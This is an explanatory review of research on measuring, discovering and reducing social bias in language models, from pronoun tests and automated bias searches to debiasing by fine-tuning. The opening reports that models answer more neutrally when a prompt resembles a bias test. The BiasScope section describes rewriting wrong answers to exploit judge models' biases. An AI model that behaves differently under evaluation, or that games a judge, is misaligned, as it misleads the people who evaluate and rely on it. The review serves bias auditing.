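A model may also behave differently because a prompt resembles a bias test. Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied this in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*. They gave six open models prompts about people with features such as long hair or a moustache, and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They varied whether the prompt gave an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. To mention gender, for example, they changed "The word that immediately comes to mind" to "The gendered pronoun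 that immediately comes to mind".

Prompts that looked more like a test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. The researchers measured the total change as the share of probability that moved from one pronoun to another. For example, if "he" falls from 60% to 30%, "they" rises from 10% to 40% and "she" stays at 30%, the total change is 0.3. Most models averaged about 0.5, but Llama 3.1 8B changed much less. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the scores shifted, and some reversed direction.

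They don't conclude that models know when someone is testing them. Models may have learned that texts about gender use "they" more often. Asking for a gendered pronoun also differs from asking for any word, so part of the shift may be unrelated to testing. Whatever the cause, a test that mentions gender may make a model look more neutral than it is for the many users who never raise the subject. This is consistent with Watson and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 used "they" more often after a remark about choosing a pronoun.

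### When harmless rewording changes the verdict

Changes that have nothing to do with gender can affect the scores too. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) reworded the Winogender sentences without changing who the pronoun referred to. In a sentence about an engineer and a client, they might replace "future payments" with "upcoming payments", or add that the client had just returned from the beach. A program built on a model called SpanBERT looked less biased than a small question-answering model on the original sentences, but more biased than that model when the sentences had an extra clause about the client or a similar participant.

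They also altered a test that checks whether a model wrongly infers from "The doctor bought a bagel" that a man bought one. Negating the verbs ("did not buy") cut one model's bias score from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its ranking relative to another model. These models are old and misread sentences more often than current ones, so newer models may be less sensitive to such changes.

If a score depends heavily on wording, it can't predict other behavior well. Statisticians call a test reliable if it correlates strongly with an equivalent version of itself, and low reliability weakens its correlation with everything else:

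observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Some of the low correlations that Lum and colleagues found may reflect noise in the measurements. If a pronoun test had a reliability of 0.5 and a measure of bias in stories had a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would be only √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, even if the underlying biases matched perfectly. They report that their narrow test varied more with wording than the stories, personas and exercises did. Averaging over many wordings would reduce the noise, but a published score from one set of sentences is a poor basis for choosing between models.

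### What the social sciences ask of a measure

Social scientists often measure things they can't observe directly, such as prejudice or intelligence. They expect a test to have construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. Abdullah X cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model tests, which found recurring weaknesses in how the tests defined and scored abstract ideas. Lum and colleagues used a narrow test to compare seven models on three measures of bias. Llama 2 13B was the least biased by neutrality, the large Flan-PaLM by skew and the medium Flan-PaLM by stereotype. All three results came from the same word probabilities, so a claim that one of these models is the least biased means little without a definition of bias.

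One way to check construct validity is to see whether a test's scores correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same thing than with scores on tests of something else. If scores on a pronoun test rise and fall mainly with reading ability, the test probably measures reading. Many of the pronoun errors that Gautam and colleagues found in long passages were reading errors in which the models had confused two people.

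A test should also resemble the situations that people want to draw conclusions about, which psychologists call ecological validity. Participants in psychology experiments often change their behavior when they guess the purpose, so researchers may hide the important questions among unrelated ones. Gao and Kreiss suggest doing the same with language models, using many different prompts, and reporting how much the scores vary. The same concerns apply to surveys of models' cultural values.

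*Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) describes a practical drawback of realistic tests, which is that a test designed for one use is badly suited to comparing many models. Tests of word probabilities are far from ordinary use, so the study tried a compromise, asking models whether one sentence follows from another. This was no better than using word probabilities. Lum and colleagues don't recommend their own stories and exercises as a general replacement either. In their view, a teacher concerned about gender in example sentences needs to test a model on the kind of sentences the class will use.

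## How can biases that nobody thought to look for be found?

Pronoun tests, word association tests and dialect tests check for biases that someone already suspected. *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models* (Kruspe, 2024) gives an example of a bias that nobody had listed in advance. ChatGPT wrote a story about the careers of two friends, one tall and one short, that seemed to reflect a stereotype about height. Few bias tests cover height, and one story could be a coincidence. Researchers have since tried to find unanticipated biases by searching thousands of stories for patterns, or by using one model to list factors that might influence another model's decisions and then testing those factors.

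### What a fixed list misses

Kruspe points out that most test datasets cover a few well-known biases, such as gender, race and religion. A model that helps with medical diagnosis might also react to a patient's weight or marital status, and a doctor could not easily tell. Listing every group to test is impractical because characteristics combine. Ten characteristics with four possible values each give 40 groups defined by one characteristic, 720 defined by two and 7,680 defined by three.

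The simplest way to find such biases is to test more characteristics. In *Detecting Subtle Biases*, Bali, Farsi and colleagues (2026) added five: attitude to AI, fitness, residency status, political ideology and education. They wrote up results from 1,016 short scenarios, 150 about neutral actions, such as eating lunch, and the rest about ethical or unethical ones. They asked 12 GPT, Gemini and Llama models how likely people in each group were to take each action, then converted the ratings into shares that add up to 1. A group's score is its average share for ethical actions minus its average share for unethical ones.

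In an invented example, a model rates AI adopters, undecided people and AI sceptics 4, 3 and 3 out of 5 for an honest action, and 2, 3 and 5 for a dishonest one. The sceptics' share of the total is 0.3 for the honest action and 0.5 for the dishonest one, so their score is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. In the real test, GPT-5's scores were −0.27 for AI sceptics and 0.16 for AI adopters. Sceptics, capitalists and overweight people scored below zero in all 12 models. Immigrants scored zero in four models but −0.51 in Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are relative, because one group's share can only rise if another's falls.

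These are useful findings about neglected groups, but people still chose the five characteristics, and the study can't reveal a bias about anything else.

The answer format can also hide a bias. Healey, Byrum and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Nuanced Bias in Large Language Model Free Response Answers*, took questions from a multiple-choice bias test and had a model answer them in its own words. In one question, parents choose a male preschool teacher over a woman with less experience and bad reviews. Asked who was a bad preschool teacher, the model replied that it would be unfair to conclude that the woman was. When the researchers swapped the genders, it named the man. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, so someone has to compare them to see the unequal treatment.

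### Uncertainty and explanations as clues

Kruspe proposed two ways for users to notice a bias without knowing in advance what it is. One is to look for signs that a model is uncertain. If some of its training text repeats a stereotype and some contradicts it, the model may answer inconsistently. A user could paraphrase the prompt, run it several times or on several models, or ask the model how confident it is, and look closely at any answers that vary.

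The other approach is to look for an explanation of the model's answer. A user could delete or swap words in the prompt and see which changes affect the answer. A researcher could train a simpler model to imitate the large one, then study the simpler model to find combinations of factors that matter. Asking the model for step-by-step reasoning might also help.

Kruspe didn't test any of this on language models. The paper contains the height story and two mock-ups of tools, one that offers alternative translations and one that highlights influential words in a medical text. It cites research that links bias and uncertainty in other kinds of neural network, such as those that rank search results.

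Uncertainty looks like the weaker clue. Kruspe acknowledges that a model can be uncertain for many reasons besides bias, and that a bias may cause no uncertainty if it is common enough in the training data. Later results show that the second problem is serious. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 linked men with careers so consistently that repeated runs would have shown almost no variation. Comparing different models wouldn't have exposed the bias against AI sceptics either, since all 12 leaned the same way. Changing the prompt and checking how the answer changes has proved more useful, and other researchers have automated this method.

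### Searching through what models write

Researchers can let a model write freely and look for patterns, instead of asking about particular stereotypes. Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues did this in *BiasDora* (2024), a study of models that handle both text and images. They had the models complete prompts with words, generate images and describe images. They found associations that earlier studies had not discussed, only some of which matched real-world prejudices.

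*Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (Pan, Raj and Zhu, 2026) uses whole stories because a single word reveals little about how a model portrays someone in a particular situation.

1. A model writes stories of up to ten sentences about one or two characters in one of 87 places, such as a school. A name or description indicates each character's gender, race or religion.
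2. A second model lists each character's main traits and splits up compound ones. A program then merges traits with nearly the same meaning.
3. For each trait and type of place, the researchers calculate how distinctive the trait is of each group. They also run a chi-squared test, which gives the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the trait had nothing to do with the group. They keep the trait if this probability, called the p-value, is below 5%.
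4. The second model removes traits that belong to a group by definition, such as "female" for women.

The researchers tested three fairly small models and collected nearly 30,000 two-character stories for each model and prompt style. In stories by Llama 3.2 3B, they found 277 associations for women, 167 for men and between 590 and 684 for each of four racial groups. Women in the stories were often nervous in legal settings and anxious in healthcare settings. Some associations were less familiar, such as the one between Black characters and entrepreneurship.

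The two-character stories were mostly cheerful, so the researchers also asked for stories about difficulties and conflict. Associations such as Asian characters struggling to communicate were much more common in these stories. Searching only the ordinary stories would largely have missed them, so even an open-ended method depends on which prompts people think to use.

The large totals are also partly due to how the study measures distinctiveness:

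distinctiveness = (group's stories with the trait − lowest count in any other group) ÷ all of the group's stories

Suppose there are 100 stories about each of four groups, and a trait appears in 30, 29, 28 and 5 of them. The first three groups score 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23, the differences between their rates and the fourth group's. The method can therefore record the trait as an association for all three, although the main difference is its rarity in the fourth. Being anxious in legal settings was among the three strongest racial associations for both white and Asian characters. Comparing each group with the average of the others would have been easier to interpret.

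### Testing factors that another model suggests

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that looks for factors that affect a model's decisions but aren't among the reasons the model gives. The system tests whether a group's identity changes a decision, which patterns in stories can't show.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was suspiciously high for a janitor and rejected the application. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the application. Implicit bias can therefore persist when a model writes out its reasoning, as it did in the medical tests. A single pair proves little because a model's answers vary from run to run,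 so the system looks for consistent differences over hundreds or thousands of pairs.

1. **Suggest factors.** A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts. OpenAI's o3 reads three from each group and suggests factors that might influence a decision, with instructions for adding and removing each one. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. **Rewrite the applications.** GPT-4.1 mini writes two versions of each application, for example with and without fluent Spanish. GPT-5.2 checks a sample of these pairs, and the system drops the factor unless at least 75% of them change little else that matters.
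3. **Set aside factors the model already mentions.** The system drops a factor if the tested model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications.
4. **Compare decisions.** The model judges both versions of 200 applications, and the system keeps doubling the sample. It also drops a factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the two decisions differ.
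5. **Stop early where possible.** The system records a factor once the evidence is very strong, and drops it if it has almost no chance of passing the test.

The statistical test, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs where the decisions differ. Suppose the model judges 200 pairs and its decisions differ in 30 of them. In 22 it approves only the version with the factor, and in 8 only the version without it. The effect size is (22 − 8) ÷ 200, or 7 percentage points. If the factor had no effect, the 30 pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen about 1.6% of the time.

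### How many finds would chance produce?

A p-value of 1.6% is reasonable evidence if someone tests a single factor, but not if they test 100 factors and report the ones that look interesting. If none of the 100 has any effect, testing each at the 5% level will produce about five false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is more than 99%.

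A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 factors, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.05%. The expected number of false finds is then 0.05, and the probability of getting at least one is at most 5%. The split of 22 to 8 would no longer count as a find.

Checking the results repeatedly as the sample grows also makes false positives more likely, so Arcuschin and colleagues require stronger evidence at earlier checks. With 100 factors, a result halfway through the data would need a p-value below roughly one in a million, compared with one in 2,000 at the end.

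These precautions make it easier to miss real biases. The researchers estimate that, with 1,600 pairs of which 20% differ, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.1 percentage points. At the 0.1% level, the effect must be 4.6 points for the same chance of detection. In a separate test of 281 factors in Gemma 2 9B, presenting a loan applicant as African American raised approvals by 1.8 points, with a p-value of 0.2%. This result would have been significant in a study of that factor alone, but the threshold corrected for testing 281 factors was about 0.018%. A broad search therefore can't replace targeted tests for biases that people already suspect.

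Pan and colleagues' 5% threshold is better at picking up faint patterns, but some of the hundreds of associations they found are probably false positives.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three tasks: deciding whether to interview applicants for a software engineering job, approve loans and admit students to a university. The search produced 52 findings, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and an average of 3.4. The number of distinct biases is smaller, because the system counted different ways of testing the same factor separately, such as six versions of gender in hiring.

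The table shows the effects that earlier work on the same kinds of decision had not covered.

| Factor | Task | Model | Increase in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ 32B | 4.0 |
| Correct English | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Correct English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 |
| Correct English | Loans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
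| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 |

The preference for correct English resembles dialect prejudice, since the applicants' finances were identical. The search also found familiar biases about gender and race, but they all favoured women or minority groups. The researchers suggest that post-training may have overcorrected for older biases, though they didn't test this. Their hiring task covered only one occupation, so we don't know whether the models would also favour women for stereotypically female jobs.

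The system deliberately leaves out effects that a model explains openly, which can be much larger. In a hiring test, correct English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, more than three times the largest of the 52 effects. The system excluded this result because the model cited English proficiency in 79% of its responses, though an employer would still want to know about it.

For the same reason, a short list of hidden biases doesn't mean a model is fair. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in university admissions, mainly because it discusses applicants' backgrounds freely. It cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

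The results were fairly repeatable. In five runs of the loan search on Gemma 3 12B, a gender effect appeared every time, effects of correct English and formal tone appeared four times, and a preference for ethnic minorities appeared only twice. The researchers also planted 40 secret biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions, and the system detected 34. The planted biases were much easier to find than a 3-point effect, because the model had instructions to always approve or reject according to the factor.

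Strict testing screens out borderline results, so the list of biases is incomplete. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because of this screening, but the effects that pass are, if anything, likely to be overestimates, since a weak effect is more likely to pass when chance has exaggerated it.

The whole search cost about $5,000, or $97 per find, so a company could afford to repeat it for a system it plans to use.

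### Blind spots, messy rewrites and fair reasons

The system can only test what o3 suggests after reading 30 applications. Height would be unlikely to come up if no application mentioned it. The prompt also includes an instruction to pay special attention to protected characteristics, which steers o3 towards biases people already know about. This may be one reason most of the biases found concerned gender and race. People can add their own suggestions, but then the search again depends partly on what they think of.

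Rewriting an application can also change more than the intended factor. To make a CV longer, GPT-4.1 mini added new responsibilities and achievements, so a preference for the longer version might have been justified. To test school prestige, it replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a lower-level qualification from a community college. The quality check removed both factors and 233 of the other 554.

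Some problems remained. In the study's example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan for a holiday to "relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants one for a holiday with family. The model may have reacted to the mention of family as well as the tone.

The preference for Spanish is also ambiguous, because a model might be responding to the language skill itself or to Spanish as a sign of Hispanic identity. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by testing four languages on four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0. Mandarin had a large effect in one model and little or none in the others. This suggests that ethnicity plays some part, but the evidence is weak. Each result came from only 200 pairs, and none passed the full test. The four models also didn't include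 QwQ 32B, which had shown the original Spanish effect.

Even a real effect isn't necessarily unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, which is broader than social bias. A lender has good reason to prefer applicants with less debt, whether or not the model mentions it. Correct English may matter for a job that involves writing, but mistakes in English are a poor reason to refuse someone a loan. The system doesn't judge whether an effect is fair, and the researchers say people should investigate each finding further rather than treat it as proof of discrimination.

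### Models that judge other models' answers

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, both to evaluate models and to choose training data. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases in these judges. Most of the biases it finds are not social. For example, a judge may prefer an answer because it contains something novel or repeats the exact wording of a source.

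The search starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A larger model, called the teacher, rewrites wrong answers to exploit these biases, and the judge model chooses between the rewritten answers and the correct ones. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on its reasoning. The teacher identifies any new biases in these explanations. The system tests each new bias on a separate set of questions, adds it to the list if the judge makes more mistakes than before, and repeats the process up to four times.

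Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven fairly small models used as judges. Answers rewritten to exploit these biases raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing. They also used the method to build a harder test for judges, on which four of five stronger models did no better than guessing.

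The counts are probably too high, because the system accepts a bias after any increase in errors. A supposed bias with no effect would pass nearly half the time by chance. Keeping only the biases that raised the error rate also inflates the average increase.

Searches for social bias also use models as judges. In Arcuschin and colleagues' system, GPT-5 mini classifies whether a response cites a factor as a reason, and it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators in 84 of 100 cases. Its errors were more often to mark a factor as cited when the annotators had not, so the system has probably discarded some hidden biases by misclassifying them as openly stated.

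## Can training on a small language task reduce wider bias?

Retraining a model from scratch to remove a bias is expensive, so researchers have tested whether fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of a narrow linguistic task is enough to reduce it. This fine-tuning usually improves scores on tests that resemble the training. Improvements on other tasks are less consistent, and the most striking one, a reduction in Llama 3's racial bias, has more than one possible explanation.

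### Swapped genders and handmade sentences

An early method was to add gender-swapped copies of sentences to a program's training text. For every sentence like "He is a doctor", researchers add "She is a doctor", so that the job appears equally often with both pronouns. Zhao and colleagues, who created WinoBias, used this method to reduce bias in English pronoun resolution. It is harder to apply in languages with grammatical gender, where changing the doctor's gender can also change articles, adjectives and other words.

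Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, compared gender-swapped text with a small handmade dataset. For each of 194 jobs, they wrote two sentences like "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". They translated these 388 sentences into German, Spanish and Hebrew and used them to fine-tune three translation systems. The test had 3,888 sentences from Winogender and WinoBias. A translation counted as correct if it gave the right gender to the person the pronoun referred to, for example "Ärztin" for a doctor whom the English sentence calls "she".

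The systems could have improved just by memorising job titles, so Saunders and Byrne also made a version of the dataset without any job from the test. They filled the gaps with sentences like "The tall woman finished her work". The table shows the percentage of people to whom each system gave the right gender.

| Fine-tuning data | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
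| Original and gender-swapped text | 64.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 |
| Handmade sentences, no jobs from the test | 71.2 | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| Handmade sentences, all 194 jobs | 78.3 | 68.6 | 65.7 |

The improvement carried over to new jobs and to sentences about two people, although each handmade training sentence mentioned only one. But much of it came from using feminine forms more often, which a model can do without relying less on stereotypes. When the training left out the test jobs, the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences fell only from 13.4 to 10.6 points in German and rose from 26.4 to 28.9 in Hebrew.

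The fine-tuned systems also became slightly worse at translating ordinary text, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. Saunders and Byrne largely avoided it by using the original system to produce each translation and the fine-tuned one only to choose between masculine and feminine forms. This kept most of the improvement in German and Spanish, and about half of it in Hebrew.

Even smaller datasets can change a bias score. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, fine-tuned BERT on just 10 passages in which they had replaced words like "he" with phrases like "he or she". BERT's score fell from 57.3% to 54.6% on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. The ideal score is 50%. On StereoSet, a similar test, BERT's score fell only from 60.3% to 59.4%, and the model became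 worse at telling meaningful words from meaningless ones. Thakur and colleagues say they don't claim to have reduced gender bias in general.

### Training on gender-neutral words

Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, tested the reduction claim with a much longer list of words. They searched 200 million tokens of web text for nouns with gendered beginnings or endings, such as "spokesman" and "man-crush". Only about a fifth of the gendered beginnings and endings in their final list were feminine. They chose a neutral replacement for each noun, such as "hunter" for "huntsman" and "crew member" for "crewman". With plurals added, the list had 692 pairs, many of them role nouns.

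They then replaced gendered words in passages from news, websites and Wikipedia to make a dataset of 514,000 tokens, which they called the Tiny Heap. In a second version, they also changed "he" and "she" to singular "they", so that "He told newsmen" became "They told reporters". They fine-tuned three models on each version of the dataset, with either one or three passes through the data, which produced four fine-tuned variants of each model.

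Besides CrowS-Pairs, Bartl and Leavy used two tests, RedditBias and HONEST. RedditBias compares how predictable two matching sentences are to a model, such as "his mom is seriously devoted to cleaning" and the same sentence about his dad. A score of 0 means no overall difference, and a negative score indicates stereotyping. HONEST measures how often a model uses hurtful words to complete prompts such as "the sister should work as a". Both tests have a part about men and women and a part about LGBTQ+ people.

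The table shows each model's original score, the range of scores after fine-tuning, and how many of the four fine-tuned versions moved closer to the ideal.

| Test (ideal score) | GPT-2 | PHI-1.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (50%) | 56.9 → 54.2 to 55.0 (4 of 4) | 55.7 → 50.8 to 51.9 (4 of 4) | 60.2 → 49.0 to 56.3 (4 of 4) |
| RedditBias, men and women (0) | −1.28 → −2.01 to −0.77 (1 of 4) | −1.83 → −2.72 to −2.06 (0 of 4) | −0.50 → −2.62 to 0.22 (1 of 4) |
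| RedditBias, LGBTQ+ (0) | −1.65 → −1.09 to −0.39 (4 of 4) | −0.34 → −2.87 to −2.16 (0 of 4) | 1.50 → −0.06 to 2.18 (3 of 4) |
| HONEST, men and women (0%) | 14.0 → 10.1 to 12.4 (4 of 4) | 7.9 → 8.4 to 12.3 (0 of 4) | 3.5 → 1.2 to 4.4 (2 of 4) |
| HONEST, LGBTQ+ (0%) | 14.6 → 11.2 to 12.6 (4 of 4) | 14.2 → 11.4 to 15.4 (3 of 4) | 5.0 → 3.5 to 6.6 (2 of 4) |

Bartl and Leavy describe this as an overall reduction in stereotyping. That is true of CrowS-Pairs, where all 12 fine-tuned models improved, but scores on the other four measures combined improved in 24 of 48 cases. Every fine-tuned version of PHI-1.5, the newest of the three models, became more biased on RedditBias.

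The CrowS-Pairs improvement is also hard to interpret. Bartl and Leavy didn't fine-tune the models on the same passages with the original words left in, so the neutral words may not have caused the improvement. They also didn't test whether the models got worse at other tasks. A model that chose between sentences at random would score 50% on CrowS-Pairs, the same as an unbiased model, so damage to a model's general ability could look like a reduction in bias.

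### Reading "black" and "white" as colours

Another approach changes how a model interprets a word. *Aligned but Blind* found that post-training raised implicit racial bias in Llama 3, and tested a remedy based on its explanation for the increase.

The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about "black" and "white". In a typical implicit prompt, the model had to match these two words with "grenade" and "walkman", using each once. The explicit version asked whether the model agreed that black was more related to one object and white to the other. An implicit answer counted as biased if it paired "black" with the negative word, so random answers would count as biased 50% of the time. An explicit answer counted as biased if the model agreed with the stereotype, so the ideal score was close to 0%.

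Post-training reduced explicit bias in the 70-billion-parameter model from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. The researchers think implicit bias rose because the post-trained model reads "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, and so doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racial stereotypes.

Two variations of the test support the first part of this explanation. Instructing the model in the prompt to treat the words purely as colours hardly changed the score, which was 93.6%. Replacing the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake lowered it to 38.5%.

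The researchers also looked inside the 8-billion-parameter model, using a method called activation patching.

1. They gave the model a question asking whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and recorded the probability of each answer.
2. They ran a word association prompt and saved the model's internal numerical state for "black" or "white".
3. They put this saved state in place of the placeholder and recorded the two probabilities again.

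The score is the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race", averaged over the model's layers (its successive processing stages). In the post-trained model, it was 0.188 for ordinary word association prompts and 0.189 for prompts that said the words were colours. For prompts with names, it was −0.345, so the model could represent race when the context was clear. The base model's scores were all close to zero, which suggests that both meanings remained available.

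This is good evidence that post-training changed how the model reads the two words, but weaker evidence that it made the model more prejudiced. The researchers count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, so the double meaning of "black" may inflate these scores, as it probably did in other word association tests. With names, the post-trained model made the biased pairing less often than chance. The result is therefore compatible with Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training changes stereotypes only modestly.

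### Teaching the model that the words can mean race

If the explanation is right, making the model more likely to represent the concept of race should reduce the bias. The researchers tested this on the post-trained 8-billion-parameter model, whose implicit bias score was 97.3%.

They first used activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs. They saved the model's states for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the word association prompts. The average score fell to 71.2%. Steering worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

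They then fine-tuned the model on 431 examples written by GPT-4o. Each input used "black" and "white" ambiguously, for instance by asking whether white and black get the same consideration at work. The output made the racial meaning clear, in this case by stating that Black and White employees often experience workplace policies differently because of bias. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They added these weights to the first 20 layers, the last 12 or all 32.

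They also tested the fine-tuned models on explicit prompts and on 1,080 BBQ questions about Black and White people. BBQ is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, and each question comes in two forms. In an invented example, a Black man and a White man leave a shop, and the question is which of them stole something. In the ambiguous form, the text gives no clue, so the right answer is that we can't tell. In the other form, an extra sentence makes clear who did it.

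| Layers trained | Implicit bias (%) | Explicit bias (%) | Biased BBQ answers (%) | No clear answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 61.1 | 46.5 | 0.7 |
| Early | 42.4 | 11.5 | 26.4 | 3.7 |
| Late | 58.7 | 15.1 | 40.7 | 17.4 |
| All | not stated | 0.5 | 31.1 | 16.8 |

The ideal score on the implicit test is 50%, not zero. The early-layer model scored 42.4%, 7.6 points below the ideal, and the late-layer model scored 58.7%, 8.7 points above it, so training the early layers came only slightly closer. The BBQ results are better evidence that training the early layers is more useful.

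The BBQ improvement is also the most important result for the claim that training on a small language task can reduce wider bias. The share of biased answers fell by 20 percentage points, even though the 431 examples contained no multiple-choice questions about who did something.

### Word meaning or talk of fairness?

The researchers conclude that the model became less biased because it became more aware of race. The training doesn't establish this, because the examples gave "black" and "white" a racial meaning and also discussed discrimination in their outputs. The model might have learned from those discussions to answer any question about race cautiously, regardless of what it had learned about the meaning of the words.

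The BBQ result makes this alternative more plausible. BBQ questions describe people, so a model is unlikely to mistake "Black" for a colour, and teaching it the racial meaning should make little difference. The improvement more likely came from the statements about inequality.

The steering experiment is better evidence for the researchers' explanation, because the inserted phrase mentioned race but not fairness. Steering moved the implicit score a little over halfway to 50%, which suggests that meaning matters in the word association test. But the experiment doesn't fully separate race from fairness, because the model's internal state for "black" after the word "Race" may include much of what the model has learned about racism. The researchers didn't report whether steering changed BBQ answers.

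Other recent work supports the idea that models can use knowledge about bias to avoid it. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) used three yes/no questions about race and problem-solving to find neurons (small units in a model's internal calculation) that encode knowledge of bias. Strengthening those neurons reduced several other racial stereotypes. Neurons found with questions about gender or religion reduced racial stereotypes about as well as those found with questions about race. Apsel and Jones similarly found that some models became less biased on word association tests when they used reasoning, without any retraining.

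### How non-answers affect the scores

Fine-tuning sometimes made the model write a positive statement about race without answering the question, even when the text made the right answer clear. *Aligned but Blind* scores a response 1 if it shows bias and 0 otherwise, so a non-answer gets the same score as an unbiased answer. A model could get a perfect score on the explicit prompts or BBQ by never answering.

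The effect of this rule is easy to estimate:

bias among actual answers = biased responses ÷ (1 − share of non-answers)

The study doesn't specify which prompts its non-answer rates cover, but the description fits BBQ. If they do cover BBQ, adjusting for non-answers raises the early-layer model's score only from 26.4% to 27.4%, so its improvement is real. The score for training all layers rises from 31.1% to 37.4%. The score for training the late layers rises from 40.7% to 49.3%, slightly worse than the original model's 46.8%, so non-answers would account for all of the late-layer model's apparent improvement.

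The study doesn't give separate non-answer rates for the word association test. If 15% of the early-layer model's responses on that test were non-answers, almost 50% of the remaining responses would be biased, and the apparent overshoot to 42.4% would disappear. But non-answers would have to make up 56% of the responses to explain the whole fall from 97.3%, which seems unlikely.

A model that avoids answering will get BBQ's clear questions wrong. *I CAN Debias* (2026), which fine-tunes selected neurons on part of BBQ, uses these questions to distinguish less biased models from ones that refuse too often. *Aligned but Blind* reports only the share of biased answers, so a model that answered "we can't tell" to every question would also appear to have improved.

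### Do other biases improve too?

*Aligned but Blind* tested only versions of Llama 3, and all its tests concerned Black and White people. The results therefore don't show whether the training would make a model fairer to women, Muslims or other racial groups. The researchers suggest studying gender and other groups in future work.

Studies of other methods disagree about how far improvements spread. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reduced gender and race bias in three older models and found that scores for religion, nationality, physical appearance and socioeconomic status also improved. However, it measured all of these with CrowS-Pairs, where 50% means no preference between more and less stereotyped sentences. One model's score fell from 58.2% to 46.2%, so it had begun to prefer the less stereotyped ones.

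*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four ways of reducing bias on ten models and measured bias by gender, profession, religion and race. Reducing one kind of bias often affected the others, and could make a model more biased or less coherent overall. None of the methods was fine-tuning on a small language task, so the results don't directly contradict *Aligned but Blind*, but they show that reducing racial bias may not help other groups.

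### Does the improvement survive later training?

Companies often fine-tune a general model for tasks such as sorting job applications or removing hateful posts. A reduction in bias is more useful if it remains after this fine-tuning.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found some evidence that training on a small task can reduce wider bias. They trained RoBERTa on one dataset with a method for reducing bias, then fine-tuned it on another dataset without that method. In one experiment, both datasets were for detecting hate speech, and they measured how often the model correctly classified harmless newspaper sentences mentioning groups such as Muslims. Training only on the second dataset gave 73.1% accuracy. Training on the first dataset beforehand raised this to 77.0% without the bias method and 81.2% with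 it. The method therefore accounted for only about half of the improvement, and the results varied a lot between runs.

In most of the experiments, both stages involved the same type of task. In the one exception, the model first learned to identify people's jobs from short biographies and then to resolve pronouns. The gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped WinoBias sentences was 10.5 points with an ordinary first stage and 9.3 with one designed to reduce bias, but only 8.0 with no first stage.

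Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached a more negative conclusion. They reduced gender bias in RoBERTa's representation of words, then fine-tuned it to identify 28 occupations from online biographies. However much bias they removed beforehand, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

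The data for the final task mattered much more than the original bias. In the researchers' statistical model, reducing the original bias by as much as their method had for nurses changed the ratio of correct answers for women and men by only 0.5%. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies for an occupation was associated with a 6.5% change. But when the researchers balanced the numbers of male and female biographies, the bias hardly changed. The share of "she" biographies apparently reflected other differences in how people write about men and women in those jobs.

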